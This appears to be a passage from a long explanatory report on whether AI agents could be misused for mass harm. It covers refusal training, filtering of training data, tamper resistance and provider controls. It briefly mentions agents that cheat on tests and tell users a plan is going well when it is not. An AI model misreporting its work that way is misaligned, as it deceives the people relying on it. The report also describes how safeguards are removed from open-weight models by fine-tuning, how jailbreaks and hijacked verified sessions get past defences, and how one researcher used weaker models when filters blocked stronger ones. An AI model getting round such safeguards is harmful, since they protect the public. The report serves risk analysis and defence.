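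If Gwern's second argument is right, a predictor in a wrapper would probably make a clumsier agent than a model trained to act. Nobody knows how much clumsier, because nobody has built a Scientist AI that rivals the leading models. For now the question doesn't matter in practice, because the models on sale in 2026 are already agents, so a destructive actor doesn't need to convert an oracle.

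## Whether a capable model would take on a harmful goal

Someone who builds an agent still needs the model to pursue the goal they give it. In 2023, ChaosGPT's main agent did so but its helper refused, so the episode is weak evidence either way. Bengio argued in his FAQ that people and machines take on new goals all the time, in reply to the objection that intelligence and goals can't be separated.

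He concedes there that humans can't easily swap out some goals, such as compassion, though a minority of people ignore it. He adds that a person could cause harm without asking for it, by giving the system a goal such as military victory, in which avoiding harm is not an overriding concern. Nobody yet knows how to specify a constraint like "do not harm humans" so that a machine reliably observes it.

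### Orthogonality and the values a model already has

This reply rests on the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach an end. For example, much of what a doctor knows about stopping an infection would also help someone who wanted to spread it, and having that knowledge doesn't determine whether a person will stop an infection or spread one.

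Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths and act on them. Even if they are right, an agent could be intelligent enough to cause mass harm without being intelligent enough for that. Many clever people in history have also used their intelligence cruelly.

But the thesis is about which systems are possible, and a destructive actor has to work with the ones that exist. A researcher who builds a program to play the board game Go chooses its reward and trains it from scratch. Someone who types a goal into a finished model doesn't change its weights. Training has already made the model likely to help with some things and refuse others, and those tendencies are spread through the same billions of weights as its knowledge of chemistry or French.

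A trained system may not have one goal to replace. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, discuss the idea that training produces a collection of rules of thumb, each triggered by particular situations. They reply that such a system could still plan, because planning is useful for so many tasks. The ability to plan also matters for goals that someone supplies, since today's agents already pursue whatever aim their instructions contain. The values they got from training mostly limit which instructions they will follow, so a destructive actor who can get around those limits doesn't need to replace the values.

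### What refusal training does

After its initial training on text, a model will continue almost any document, including a dangerous one. Developers then train it on people's ratings of its answers to make highly rated answers more likely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, as the main way of making models helpful and harmless. In a variant called constitutional AI, a language model rather than people supplies the feedback.

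The same training teaches a model to help and to refuse, and these aims conflict when a user wants something dangerous. Many jailbreaks exploit that conflict. Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and train it to resist those attacks. But they need an example of each weakness before they can train against it, so new attacks keep working. In one project, members of the public submitted more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

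Refusal training also leaves the underlying knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that found fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, rarely alters what the model can do. It usually adds a thin layer over the model's existing abilities, and a little more training can bring them back.

The provider of a hosted model can fix its safeguards when somebody finds a way around them, but someone who has the weights can keep training the model until the safeguards are gone. UK AISI, the British institute that ran the simulated break-ins, warns that people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards quickly and cheaply. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models in 2026 and bypassed the protections of all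 21.

Many people have already deliberately removed the safeguards from AI models. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, puts the number of such models at 7,000. Most of these people presumably had no interest in mass murder, but a destructive actor could use their models.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The most that a practical defence can do is make the work burdensome. (Bengio is one of the co-authors, so he has not become more optimistic about this step since 2023.)

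### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals can't recover knowledge the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several language models from scratch, identical except for their training data. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The team tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons.

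The team first checked each document against a list of suspicious terms. About 92 percent of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data. In the stricter version of the filter, the team discarded the rest. In the looser version, they also discarded the rest for most of the training, but for the final stage, when the main model is trained on selected, higher-quality material, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents and restored roughly half of them. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

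The standard test for dangerous biological knowledge, WMDP-Bio, has multiple-choice questions on harmless facts that tend to go with dangerous expertise. A model can beat chance without knowing those facts, since always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent and random guessing scores 25 percent. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, which left 868. They also prepared a version with 1,076 questions in which the model scores each answer separately and can't compare them. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and common sense did not decline.

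The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Defences that developers add after the initial training had usually failed within a few hundred steps, and often within a few dozen.

O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 training steps many. Anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be harder to find, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. But nobody knows how much such material an attacker would need.

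The filtered models also did well when given a passage containing the answer. This is a serious weakness of filtering for agents, which can search the web for such passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool, so the model would add little. That argument is stronger for chatbots than for agents, because an agent can also act on what it finds.

It is also unclear how well the result carries over to stronger models. The test models were small, hadn't learned to follow instructions, and were weaker than other open models of their size. Casper and colleagues cite work in which filtering appeared to have little effect on gpt-oss, OpenAI's 2025 open-weight models, though they suspect that details of the filter matter. In October 2026, UK AISI assessed filtering in open-weight protein models and found that it was effective and selective but might not withstand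 fine-tuning.

Filtering works better for some dangers than for others. A developer can remove much of virology and still have a useful general model. Hacking is harder to remove because defending networks takes much the same knowledge as attacking them. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem. This is unfortunate because hacking is the harmful work at which agents have improved most visibly.

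Removing toxic or generally harmful text from training data does not reliably produce a model that refuses harmful requests. Some models trained this way were easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering affects facts and tendencies differently. A precise fact appears in a small number of documents, which a developer can leave out. But a model doesn't need any particular fact to be willing to comply, and it may even need to learn what harm looks like in order to avoid it. Filtering therefore does little to stop an agent from accepting a harmful goal, though it may leave the agent less able to achieve it.

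### Training a model to resist tampering

Other researchers try to make a finished model hard to alter. In circuit breaking, they train the model so that harmful material scrambles its internal activity while ordinary material produces the usual activity. In latent adversarial training, they disturb the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and train it to behave well anyway.

O'Brien and colleagues compared both methods with filtering. As long as nobody altered the weights, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering overall and better on multiple-choice questions. Further training quickly undid it, even on harmless Wikipedia text, so a hospital adapting such a model to its own records could destroy the safeguard by accident. The same harmless training had no effect on what the filtered models knew about dangerous biology.

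Circuit breaking made models worse at using dangerous information from a passage in their prompt, which filtering could not do, so the two methods together resisted a wider range of attacks than either alone. But none of the tested defenses withstood an attack that combined further training with such a passage.

They also tried teaching models falsehoods, using biology papers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to be incorrect. Adding this to filtering had no convincing benefit, and it often raised the models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that even false biology taught the models enough about the field to guess better.

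Developers have started to use some of these defences. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI applied some of them to gpt-oss and reported that even versions it had fine-tuned for harm did not reach its threshold for high capability. That 2025 result is weak evidence about stronger models. It also concerned what gpt-oss could do, and a more capable model with equally weak refusals would be more dangerous.

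### The attacker's own alignment problem

A model that accepts a harmful goal may still pursue it badly. An agent that cheats, as some did in METR's tests, might tell someone planning a mass murder that the plan was going well when it wasn't.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that if operators can't get an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to act reliably on their goals, they can't use it to carry out any intentional plan, including a dictatorship. By AGI they mean AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work.

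A system is statically aligned with a person if its goals match theirs at present, and dynamically aligned if its goals keep matching theirs as that person's goals change. Long plans usually need dynamic alignment, because the planner learns things and changes course. A single act may need the goals to match only briefly, and a single act by a very powerful system could be catastrophic.

Controlling an agent is also easier for some attackers than for others. An extortionist needs an agent that will stop when the victim pays. A would-be dictator needs one that will still obey after the coup. Someone who wants everyone dead needs the agent to stay on task until it succeeds, but doesn't need it to stop or to spare anyone. The need for control might therefore deter a rational criminal, but it protects least against this last kind of attacker.

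A very powerful agent could be dangerous even if nobody can steer it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung base this claim on instrumental convergence, the tendency Hinton described for capable systems to seek power whatever their goals. Critics reply that a system might do just as well with a moderate amount of power, since taking over the world has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that the drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior system, and that more resources will nearly always help achieve a goal with no limits in time or space, such as "maximise pleasure". This argument is plausible but speculative, as they acknowledge. It applies to systems that could overpower humanity, and a weaker agent that drifts off its task will usually just fail.

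How much protection the attacker's alignment problem gives therefore depends on where the model came from. An attacker who trained a powerful model from scratch would have to solve the problem alone. An attacker who uses a developer's model inherits the developer's work to make it dependable, and removing the refusals need not undo that work. This attacker still faces whatever unreliability remains, but so does every paying customer, and developers are working hard to reduce it.

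### When better alignment makes misuse easier

If attackers benefit from this work, better alignment might increase the danger from misuse. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that it must, because a completely aligned AGI by definition does whatever its operators want, so whoever controlled one could use it to dominate everyone else.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reject the argument that an aligned system is, by definition, one its operator can use to harm others. They argue that alignment is always alignment with some group, and that the people at risk are those outside it. If the group includes everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody is left outside. They still think a trade-off between alignment and preventing misuse is likely in practice, because developers' alignment methods can serve almost any purpose. Human feedback can reward cruelty as easily as kindness. Representation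 engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity, can make a model more or less honest. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI warned that it makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

Developers train models to be harmless as well as helpful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this reduces the danger, but argue that a system nobody had trained to be helpful or honest would be much less dangerous to begin with.

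Some invented numbers show when the trade-off appears. Suppose an attack requires a model to accept a harmful goal and then complete it. An early model accepts 40 percent of such goals and completes 20 percent of those it accepts, so 8 percent of attempts succeed. Alignment work then cuts acceptance to 2 percent and raises completion to 80 percent, so 1.6 percent of attempts succeed.

| Attacker's access | Before the alignment work | After it |
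|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, refusals in place | 8% | 1.6% |
| Weights, refusals removed | 20% | 80% |

The same work makes misuse by customers of the hosted model five times less likely to get through, but makes misuse four times more likely to succeed for someone who has removed the refusals. Better alignment therefore increases the danger from misuse if attackers can remove a model's refusals while keeping it dependable. Evidence from open-weight models suggests they usually can. The trade-off largely disappears if the weights stay with the provider and the refusals hold up reasonably well.

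The comparison also exaggerates how much safety researchers could achieve by holding back. Customers pay for agents that follow instructions, so companies would train models to follow them even if nobody worried about catastrophe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider only a few techniques and call the matter "necessarily speculative". Their argument is strongest against research that mainly makes models more obedient to whoever is in charge, and weaker against research on which orders a model should refuse.

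### Models that would refuse anyone

A developer could try to build a model whose own values limit what any user can make it do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that GPT-4 already refused some harmful requests, even when they came from its designers. They expect an AGI with a stable goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed, since it would be better than people at recognising and defeating attempts to exploit it.

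Making an AI less agentic reduces the danger from misalignment but may increase the danger from misuse. Bengio's Scientist AI, for example, has no goals of its own that would lead it to resist being made part of a weapon. This reverses the usual view of agency, in which a system with its own goals is more dangerous.

Building such a model faces several obstacles. Its training might miss some forms of misuse, and someone might have planted a hidden weakness during training that lets them control it later. Customers may not want an assistant that resists their requests. Even if a model strongly resists misuse while running, its weights are stored in a file. Anyone who has the file can alter a copy while it is switched off and can't resist, then try again if the altered model still refuses.

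Safety researchers also have their own reason to avoid giving AI systems values that nobody can change. Many want the systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct a system's goals after building it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that anyone who gains control of a corrigible system can redirect it to a catastrophic goal. Research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable under attack and in unfamiliar situations, could block some ways of doing this. But if developers chose a perfectly robust system's goals badly, it would keep pursuing them, and the developers could not redirect it any more than an attacker could.

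## How many people would want such an agent, and why

An agent that no longer refuses any request still does nothing until someone gives it a goal. Bengio assumed that a few people would choose a genocidal one, citing mainly the violence people already commit. Other writers had been making the same assumption for more than twenty years, usually about weapons.

### Rare people and better tools

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a wide public in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He pointed out that building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and that chemical and biological weapons tended to require large programmes. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to require none of these. Knowledge alone would be enough to use them, and their products could copy themselves. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass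 destruction" and feared that it would give terrible power to extreme individuals.

Joy's example was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people and wounded many others in a 17-year bombing campaign. Joy thought the world was lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expressed the same worry as a joke about Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady rate. In the version that Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* relays, the lowest IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Nobody has measured such a decline, and IQ is a poor guide to who could build a weapon. But the joke shows how a slow fall in the skill required can quickly increase the number of people who have it. About 1 person in 31,600 has an IQ above 160, 1 in 741 has one above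 145, and 1 in 44 has one above 130. At Yudkowsky's rate, the threshold would take 22.5 years to fall from 160 to 145, and the number of capable people would grow about 43-fold. A further fall to 130 would multiply that number by about 17.

Yudkowsky (2006) assumed that few people would knowingly press a button that caused a global catastrophe. He worried more about people who would press it because they were wrong about what it did.

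Bostrom gave the fullest version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines a history, which he calls "easy nukes", in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the imagined history, governments could neither keep the method secret for long nor remove the materials from circulation. Sooner or later people would start destroying cities out of hatred, for revenge, to extort money, under a delusion or just to see what would happen.

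Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

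How large the residual has to be to destroy civilisation depends on how much damage each member can do. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small nuclear bomb. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions, he would expect civilisation to fall within a few years, because one willing team would be enough. Easy nukes are an intermediate case. One person can't destroy civilisation with a single bomb, but a few hundred people who each destroy a city can, even if they have never heard of one another.

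Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to do such harm and that no punishment would deter them. In a population of 8 billion, that is over 8,000 people. He offers no data for the figure. He says his conclusion almost follows from the law of large numbers, given some small but appreciable chance that a randomly chosen person would want to do such harm. The law makes the total fairly predictable once the chance is known, but it can't be used to find the chance. If the chance were one in 100 billion, there would probably be no such people.

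The economist Robin Hanson questioned a different premise in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018). He doubted that technology is moving the world towards easy nukes, and warned of the drawbacks of relying too much on governance.

### Six reasons to want a dangerous agent

The people in Bostrom's residual have little in common. An extortionist and a man who hears voices may both destroy a city, but they would ask an agent for different things, and different measures would stop them. Bostrom's rate of one in a million covers all of them, so it is a poor estimate of how many people want humanity to end.

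*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes beliefs that could lead people to want human extinction. Some religious and political groups hold that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it, and that they themselves must bring this about. Some radical environmentalists think other species can flourish only without people. In 1989 the *Earth First! Journal* printed an appeal for research on a virus that would kill only humans. A third belief is strong negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering is the only moral aim. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that this view would approve of a "benevolent world-exploder", since the dead don't suffer.

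Kallenborn and Ackerman credit the philosopher Émile Torres with drawing their attention to this last view. Torres studies "agential risk", the danger from people who would destroy the world if they could, and has complained that researchers study dangerous tools far more than the people who might use them.

A much larger group wants to kill many people but doesn't want the species to end. People who commit genocide want their own side to survive. Others attack strangers out of rage or despair and give little thought to who will be left. Hendrycks and his co-authors add resentment to the anger, hatred and mental illness that Bengio listed, since people who lose their livelihoods to automation may want to retaliate. An agent that could kill millions would suit any of these people, and if they can't control it, it might kill far more than they intended.

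Coercion requires survivors, because an extortionist needs someone who can pay and a conqueror needs subjects. Kallenborn and Ackerman discuss would-be world rulers separately, because scholars disagree about whether permanent totalitarian rule counts as an existential catastrophe. Such a person might start a catastrophic war to take over afterwards, or release an artificial superintelligence believing that it shares their ideology, but would have no interest in letting an asteroid destroy the Earth. Many criminals and states have coercive aims, and they have already begun to use agents. The danger to humanity as a whole comes from threats they carry out and systems that escape their control.

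Some people would be content for AI to replace humanity. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Google's co-founder Larry Page has called AIs humanity's rightful heirs and considers it "speciesist" for humans to keep control of them. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has said that humans will not remain the crown of creation and that this is all right. Richard Sutton, another leading researcher, argues that succession to AI is inevitable and that we "should not resist" it.

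None of these statements is a proposal to kill anybody. A person can expect and even welcome AI inheriting the world in the long run without wanting to release a dangerous agent next year. Hendrycks and colleagues put such views under the same heading as deliberate release because a believer might remove controls that others consider essential. They also call the related wish to speed up AI and oppose restrictions on it "alarmingly common" among leading researchers and technology executives, though they give quotations rather than a count. This motive is unusual because some of the people who hold it build advanced AI systems for a living, whereas very few people with omnicidal beliefs could build one.

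Another motive is concern for the AI itself, which could lead people to want to free it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to become attached to chatbots that comfort and advise them, and expect some of those people to demand rights or autonomy for the chatbots. Someone who freed an AI for this reason would probably expect no harm. Their action would be dangerous only if the freed system were, so this is one of the cases where the intent route and the misalignment route overlap.

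Finally, some people are merely reckless. Bostrom includes those who would set off a bomb out of curiosity, and Yudkowsky's button-pressers have no bad intentions. The maker of ChaosGPT, whose project Bengio called a joke, typed in the most extreme goal available and published the result for an audience. Such a joke is harmless with a weak agent, but a strong one might cause a catastrophe even if the user was joking, so the number of people who could cause a catastrophe may be much larger than the number who want one.

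### What people have tried

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious organisation, is the standard example of a group with apocalyptic aims and the resources to pursue them. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that Aum had to set off a coming apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. After failing to win election to parliament, the group looked for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and for a device that could cause earthquakes. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

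Aum Shinrikyo wanted to start a final war, but its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed thirteen people, a small number given that aim. Bostrom treats Aum as a well-resourced group that would probably have used nuclear or biological weapons if it had obtained them. The case is good evidence that an organised group can want mass destruction and keep working towards it, and equally good evidence that wanting it is not enough. It doesn't show how Aum would have done with expert help at every stage.

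Aum also expected some people to survive. So did RISE, a radical environmental group that planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that such a group would avoid any method that left the planet uninhabitable. It would presumably also avoid an agent it could not later switch off. The two best examples of groups that set out to destroy the world therefore both wanted something for themselves afterwards, which gave them a reason for caution that someone who wants to kill everyone lacks.

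As of 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman had seen no group or individual outside government explicitly adopt strong negative utilitarianism as a programme for violence. Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old American, came closer to doing so in 2025. On 17 May he set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. He had left statements objecting to bringing people into existence without their consent, and investigators described his outlook as pro-mortalist, meaning he thought death was better than life. In a criminal complaint against a man accused of supplying him with chemicals, federal prosecutors said Bartkus had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives.

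Bartkus's beliefs would have justified killing everyone, yet he attacked one building. He may have wanted nothing larger or lacked the means for it, and we can't tell which from the attack. The complaint does show that someone with this kind of belief sought help from an AI system when planning an attack, which is unsurprising because a young man in 2025 could be expected to use AI to plan almost anything. It doesn't show that he depended on the chatbot, since people made car bombs long before chatbots existed.

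That year the FBI and American prosecutors also began to use the term "nihilistic violent extremism" for crimes committed out of a general hatred of society and a wish to make it collapse through indiscriminate chaos. This category is closer to Bostrom's residual than the older ones, which sort extremists by their cause. But many of the cases involve online networks that coerce children into harming themselves, so the number of investigations would be a very poor estimate of how many people want to kill everyone.

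Most terrorists want something much more limited. They "have constituencies and things they want to achieve", as Zachary Kallenborn says in George Mason University's *Schar School Scholar Warns of Existential Threats to Humanity by Terrorists* (2023). Separatists, for example, want to govern people, which they couldn't do if they killed everyone. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term. They base this on what terrorists can do as well as what they want, and in judging capability they assume that terrorists would have to find extraordinary skill among themselves.

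### The 3 percent figure

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a far larger number of dangerous people. They write that several sizable groups may want to unleash AIs to cause harm. Their first example is sociopaths and psychopaths, who "make up around 3 percent of the population". Among six billion adults, that would be 180 million people.

The figure, if correct, counts people with a type of personality. Psychologists use these terms for people who show little empathy or remorse, manipulate others and often act on impulse. Such traits remove some of the restraints on hurting people, but they don't create a wish to hurt everyone. Somebody who cares only about money, status and excitement has good reason to keep society working, because other people provide all three. If even one in a thousand of the 180 million were trying to kill as many people as possible, there would be 180,000 attackers,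 and mass murder would be routine in every large city.

Counting psychopaths also misses some of the people who matter most. The benevolent world-exploder acts out of compassion, however mistaken, the environmentalist who wants humanity gone may care deeply about other animals, and somebody might free an AI because they love it. A cold personality and a belief that everyone should die are separate traits, and the 3 percent figure doesn't measure how often they occur together.

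The 3 percent figure for psychopathy is more useful as a reminder that remorse will not restrain everyone. An extortionist or reckless experimenter who is also indifferent to the deaths of strangers won't care about an agent's side effects. Psychopathy therefore increases the danger from other motives, but the figure doesn't estimate how many people have those motives.

### Sixty people, or six thousand

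Suppose one adult in 100 million wants to kill everyone. The world has about six billion adults, so that would be 60 people. The next table shows how many people would act on that wish, at this rate and three others.

| Omnicidal share of adults | Number among 6 billion | If 1% act | If 10% act | If 50% act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 6 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 1 in 100 million | 60 | 0.6 | 6 | 30 |
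| 1 in 10 million | 600 | 6 | 60 | 300 |
| 1 in 1 million | 6,000 | 60 | 600 | 3,000 |

The largest entry in the table is 50,000 times the smallest, and both are hard to rule out. A fraction such as 0.06 is an average number of people. If the top row and a 1 percent share were right, there would be about a 1 in 17 chance that anybody acted. If only a tenth of adults can reach a sufficiently capable agent, and omnicidal people are no likelier than others to be among them, the entry of 60 falls to 6.

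A survey can't narrow the range. If researchers asked 10,000 people and nobody admitted to wanting humanity dead, they could be reasonably confident only that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000, which would allow for up to 1.8 million such adults worldwide. If the true rate were one in 100 million, they would have to ask about 300 million people to have a 95 percent chance of including one such person. At that rate, if one respondent in a thousand said yes as a joke, joke answers would outnumber serious ones by 100,000 to one.

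History is only a little more informative. Kallenborn and Ackerman name a handful of groups and thinkers with apocalyptic or anti-human views, but most people who wanted to cause mass death and saw no way to do it have left no trace, so a count of known cases is too low for a world in which the means are easy to get. The count could also be too high, because some people talk about mass death but never try to cause it. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself without hesitation to press a button if it meant millions would die, and he went on writing for decades without attacking anyone.

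Computer crime shows that the number of people willing to do harm depends on how serious the harm is. Bostrom observes that malicious hackers have many of the motives he expects in a world of easy nukes, including extortion, ideology and curiosity, and some have shut down services that whole cities rely on. But he thinks far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon, because the harm is much greater. The number of hackers is therefore at best a very loose upper limit on how many people would do that.

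The rate may also change over time. Bostrom argues that once one person has destroyed a city, everyone knows it can be done, and people who would never have thought of it begin to consider it. Publicity about a first serious attempt with an AI agent could have the same effect. The calculations above treat each person's decision as independent, but imitation would make attempts cluster.

The rate of one adult in 100 million is an illustration, not a finding, but it shows that a desire can be extremely rare and still be shared by dozens of people. At that rate, about 60 adults worldwide would want such an agent, and a psychiatrist could see patients for a whole career without meeting one of them.

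### Intent, skill and persistence

Critics of this kind of argument usually grant that omnicidal people exist but deny that it matters. They argue that to cause a catastrophe, one person has to want it, know how to do it and keep working through months of boredom and failure, and that people rarely have all three qualities. Someone in the grip of a delusion may be unable to carry out a long plan, and patient, gifted people usually prefer to do something better with their lives.

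If one in a thousand of the 60 omnicidal adults has the necessary skill, and one in ten has the necessary persistence, the expected number with both is 60 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.006. The world's population would have to be more than 160 times as large to contain one such person on average. This plausibly explains why nobody has come close to destroying humanity, even if nobody held back for moral reasons.

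The reply is that AI supplies the skill. If a capable agent does the expert's part, the factor of 0.001 drops out and the estimate rises to 6 people. This is Joy's argument with an agent in place of the knowledge he expected to be enough. It is strongest for work that an agent can do entirely on a computer, such as the simulated break-ins that the leading models of 2026 completed on their own. It is weaker where someone has to handle materials in a laboratory, which takes practice as well as instructions. An agent might then raise the factor only from one in a thousand to perhaps one in fifty, for an estimate of 0.12 people.

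Both sides of this exchange tend to treat intent and skill as independent, but they may not be. Education and a satisfying career might make a person less likely to want everyone dead, so the true number of skilled omnicides could be below 0.006. The number could also be higher, since a determined person can learn the necessary skills. Kallenborn and Ackerman mention the possibility of a radicalised computer scientist who already has access to a data centre. Such an insider would not need a new tool to make up for a lack of skill.

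There is much less evidence about persistence. Kaczynski kept up his campaign alone for 17 years, and Aum pursued several kinds of weapon despite repeated disappointments. These cases prove that people with murderous intent can be persistent, but they can't show how often this happens, because people who gave up after a week rarely enter the record. Neither case involved an attempt to kill everyone, which may attract a different sort of person.

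An agent could supply some of the persistence as well. When a step fails, its scaffold will go on requesting the next action for as long as somebody pays for the computing. The person's resolve then has to last only until the agent starts, or at most through the few occasions when it needs money, an account or physical help. This would add people who have so far posed little danger, such as someone in a rage that would have passed by morning. If one adult in a million were in such a rage for a single hour each year, that would be about 6,000 people a year, compared with 60 who have a lasting wish to do harm.

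This version of the argument is the most worrying and has the least evidence behind it. The agents of 2026 still do badly on long projects that give no clear sign of progress, so a person would have to supervise them, correct them and start again. Getting past a model's initial refusal, or waiting a week for an account to open, also takes patience. Such small obstacles would do little to stop someone as persistent as Kaczynski, but they might stop most people whose intention to cause harm lasts only an hour.

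Kallenborn and Ackerman accept that among eight billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems. They are somewhat reassured because they think existential harm is much harder for an individual to do than for several people acting together, and a group has to share the motive. Love, family loyalty or a taste for excitement may draw someone into an ordinary terrorist cell, but they assume such ties would seldom persuade anyone to help end the world. Only an ideology could hold such a group together, and few ideologies lead people to want human extinction.

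Agents weaken this protection. Someone who can run a hundred copies of a capable agent has something like a staff, without having to convert anyone or worry that they will back out over religious doubts or to protect family. Police and intelligence services would also have less to watch. Kallenborn and Ackerman advise them to monitor terrorist groups with existential aims, factions inside other groups, and apocalyptic organisations that have not yet turned violent. A lone person with a rented agent belongs to none of these. The agents might still refuse, and a provider might notice what they were doing, so the model and the company that runs it would have to provide some of the protection that reluctant accomplices used to provide.

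Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with destructive motives, the "apocalyptic residual", would cut the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many willing people a new technology would require for civilisation to fall. The number could be one, a thousand or a million. If it is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step of the possible range, halving the residual lowers the residual by about 0.3 of a step, since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3. That is 10 percent of the possibilities over a range of three steps, and 5 percent over six.

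He makes an exception for the early years of a technology, when only a small, identifiable group of people can use it. If a new biological method requires a particular type of laboratory, for example, those laboratories can screen whom they hire. It is possible to screen a few thousand applicants, but not to change the minds of 60 unknown people among six billion. Whether similar screening could work for AI depends on who can access the most capable models and how much the providers know about those users.

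## Whether providers can keep harmful users out

Bostrom thought screening could work as long as only a small, identifiable group could use a dangerous technology. The provider of a hosted model has a similar opportunity to screen users, because it can check who is asking, block requests, keep records and close accounts.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed evidence on these controls. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, run by spies, extortionists, propagandists and scientists, among others. Anthropic chose notable cases, and they can't include abuse it never noticed. The report describes no one who wanted to kill everyone, but such a person would face the same controls and could use some of the same ways around them.

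### Checking who the customer is

A provider can first turn people away when they open an account. The blogger ypyl (2026) reports in *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* that since 8 July 2026, Anthropic has asked owners of personal accounts for photo ID and a selfie if it suspects abuse or thinks the user is underage. Business customers and API users are exempt. According to the newsletter Savvy Monk, Anthropic says the checks affect only a small subset of users, whose accounts it has flagged but not banned.

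Identity checks discourage casual abusers and make it harder to open many accounts under invented names. They do little to stop someone with a clean record, and they fail if the verified identity belongs to somebody else. Anthropic describes a criminal group that took over customers' sessions at other companies just after those customers had passed genuine identity checks. The hijacker then looks like a verified customer, so the company has to rely on later controls to detect the takeover.

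Tiered access is stricter. The public gets a model with tight limits, and the provider loosens them for users it has vetted. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lets people who defend networks use its models for work that attackers also do. OpenAI also has a vetted-access programme for cyber work. Vetting can establish what a passport doesn't show, such as whether an applicant works for a security firm. It fails if an approved user turns out to be dangerous or has their login stolen.

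Criminals have already tried to get restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One Russian-speaking group, which had previously broken into hotel booking sites, attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It wanted an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen ways to reach it, but Anthropic says all of them failed.

### Blocking the request

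Once a user has an account, the next obstacle is the model's own refusals, which determined users have repeatedly got past. Providers therefore add filters, separate programs that check what the user sends or what the model writes and stop the exchange if it looks dangerous. A filter can work even when a user has persuaded the model to help. On its most capable models, Anthropic now blocks requests for things like ransomware or mass data theft as they arrive.

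Filters work best on subjects that are rare and alarming. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological filter stopped a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Filters on stronger models also blocked another researcher's work on how bird flu adapts to mammals, so the researcher could get help only from Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks. Anthropic judged this help mainly clerical and much less useful than a stronger model's would have been.

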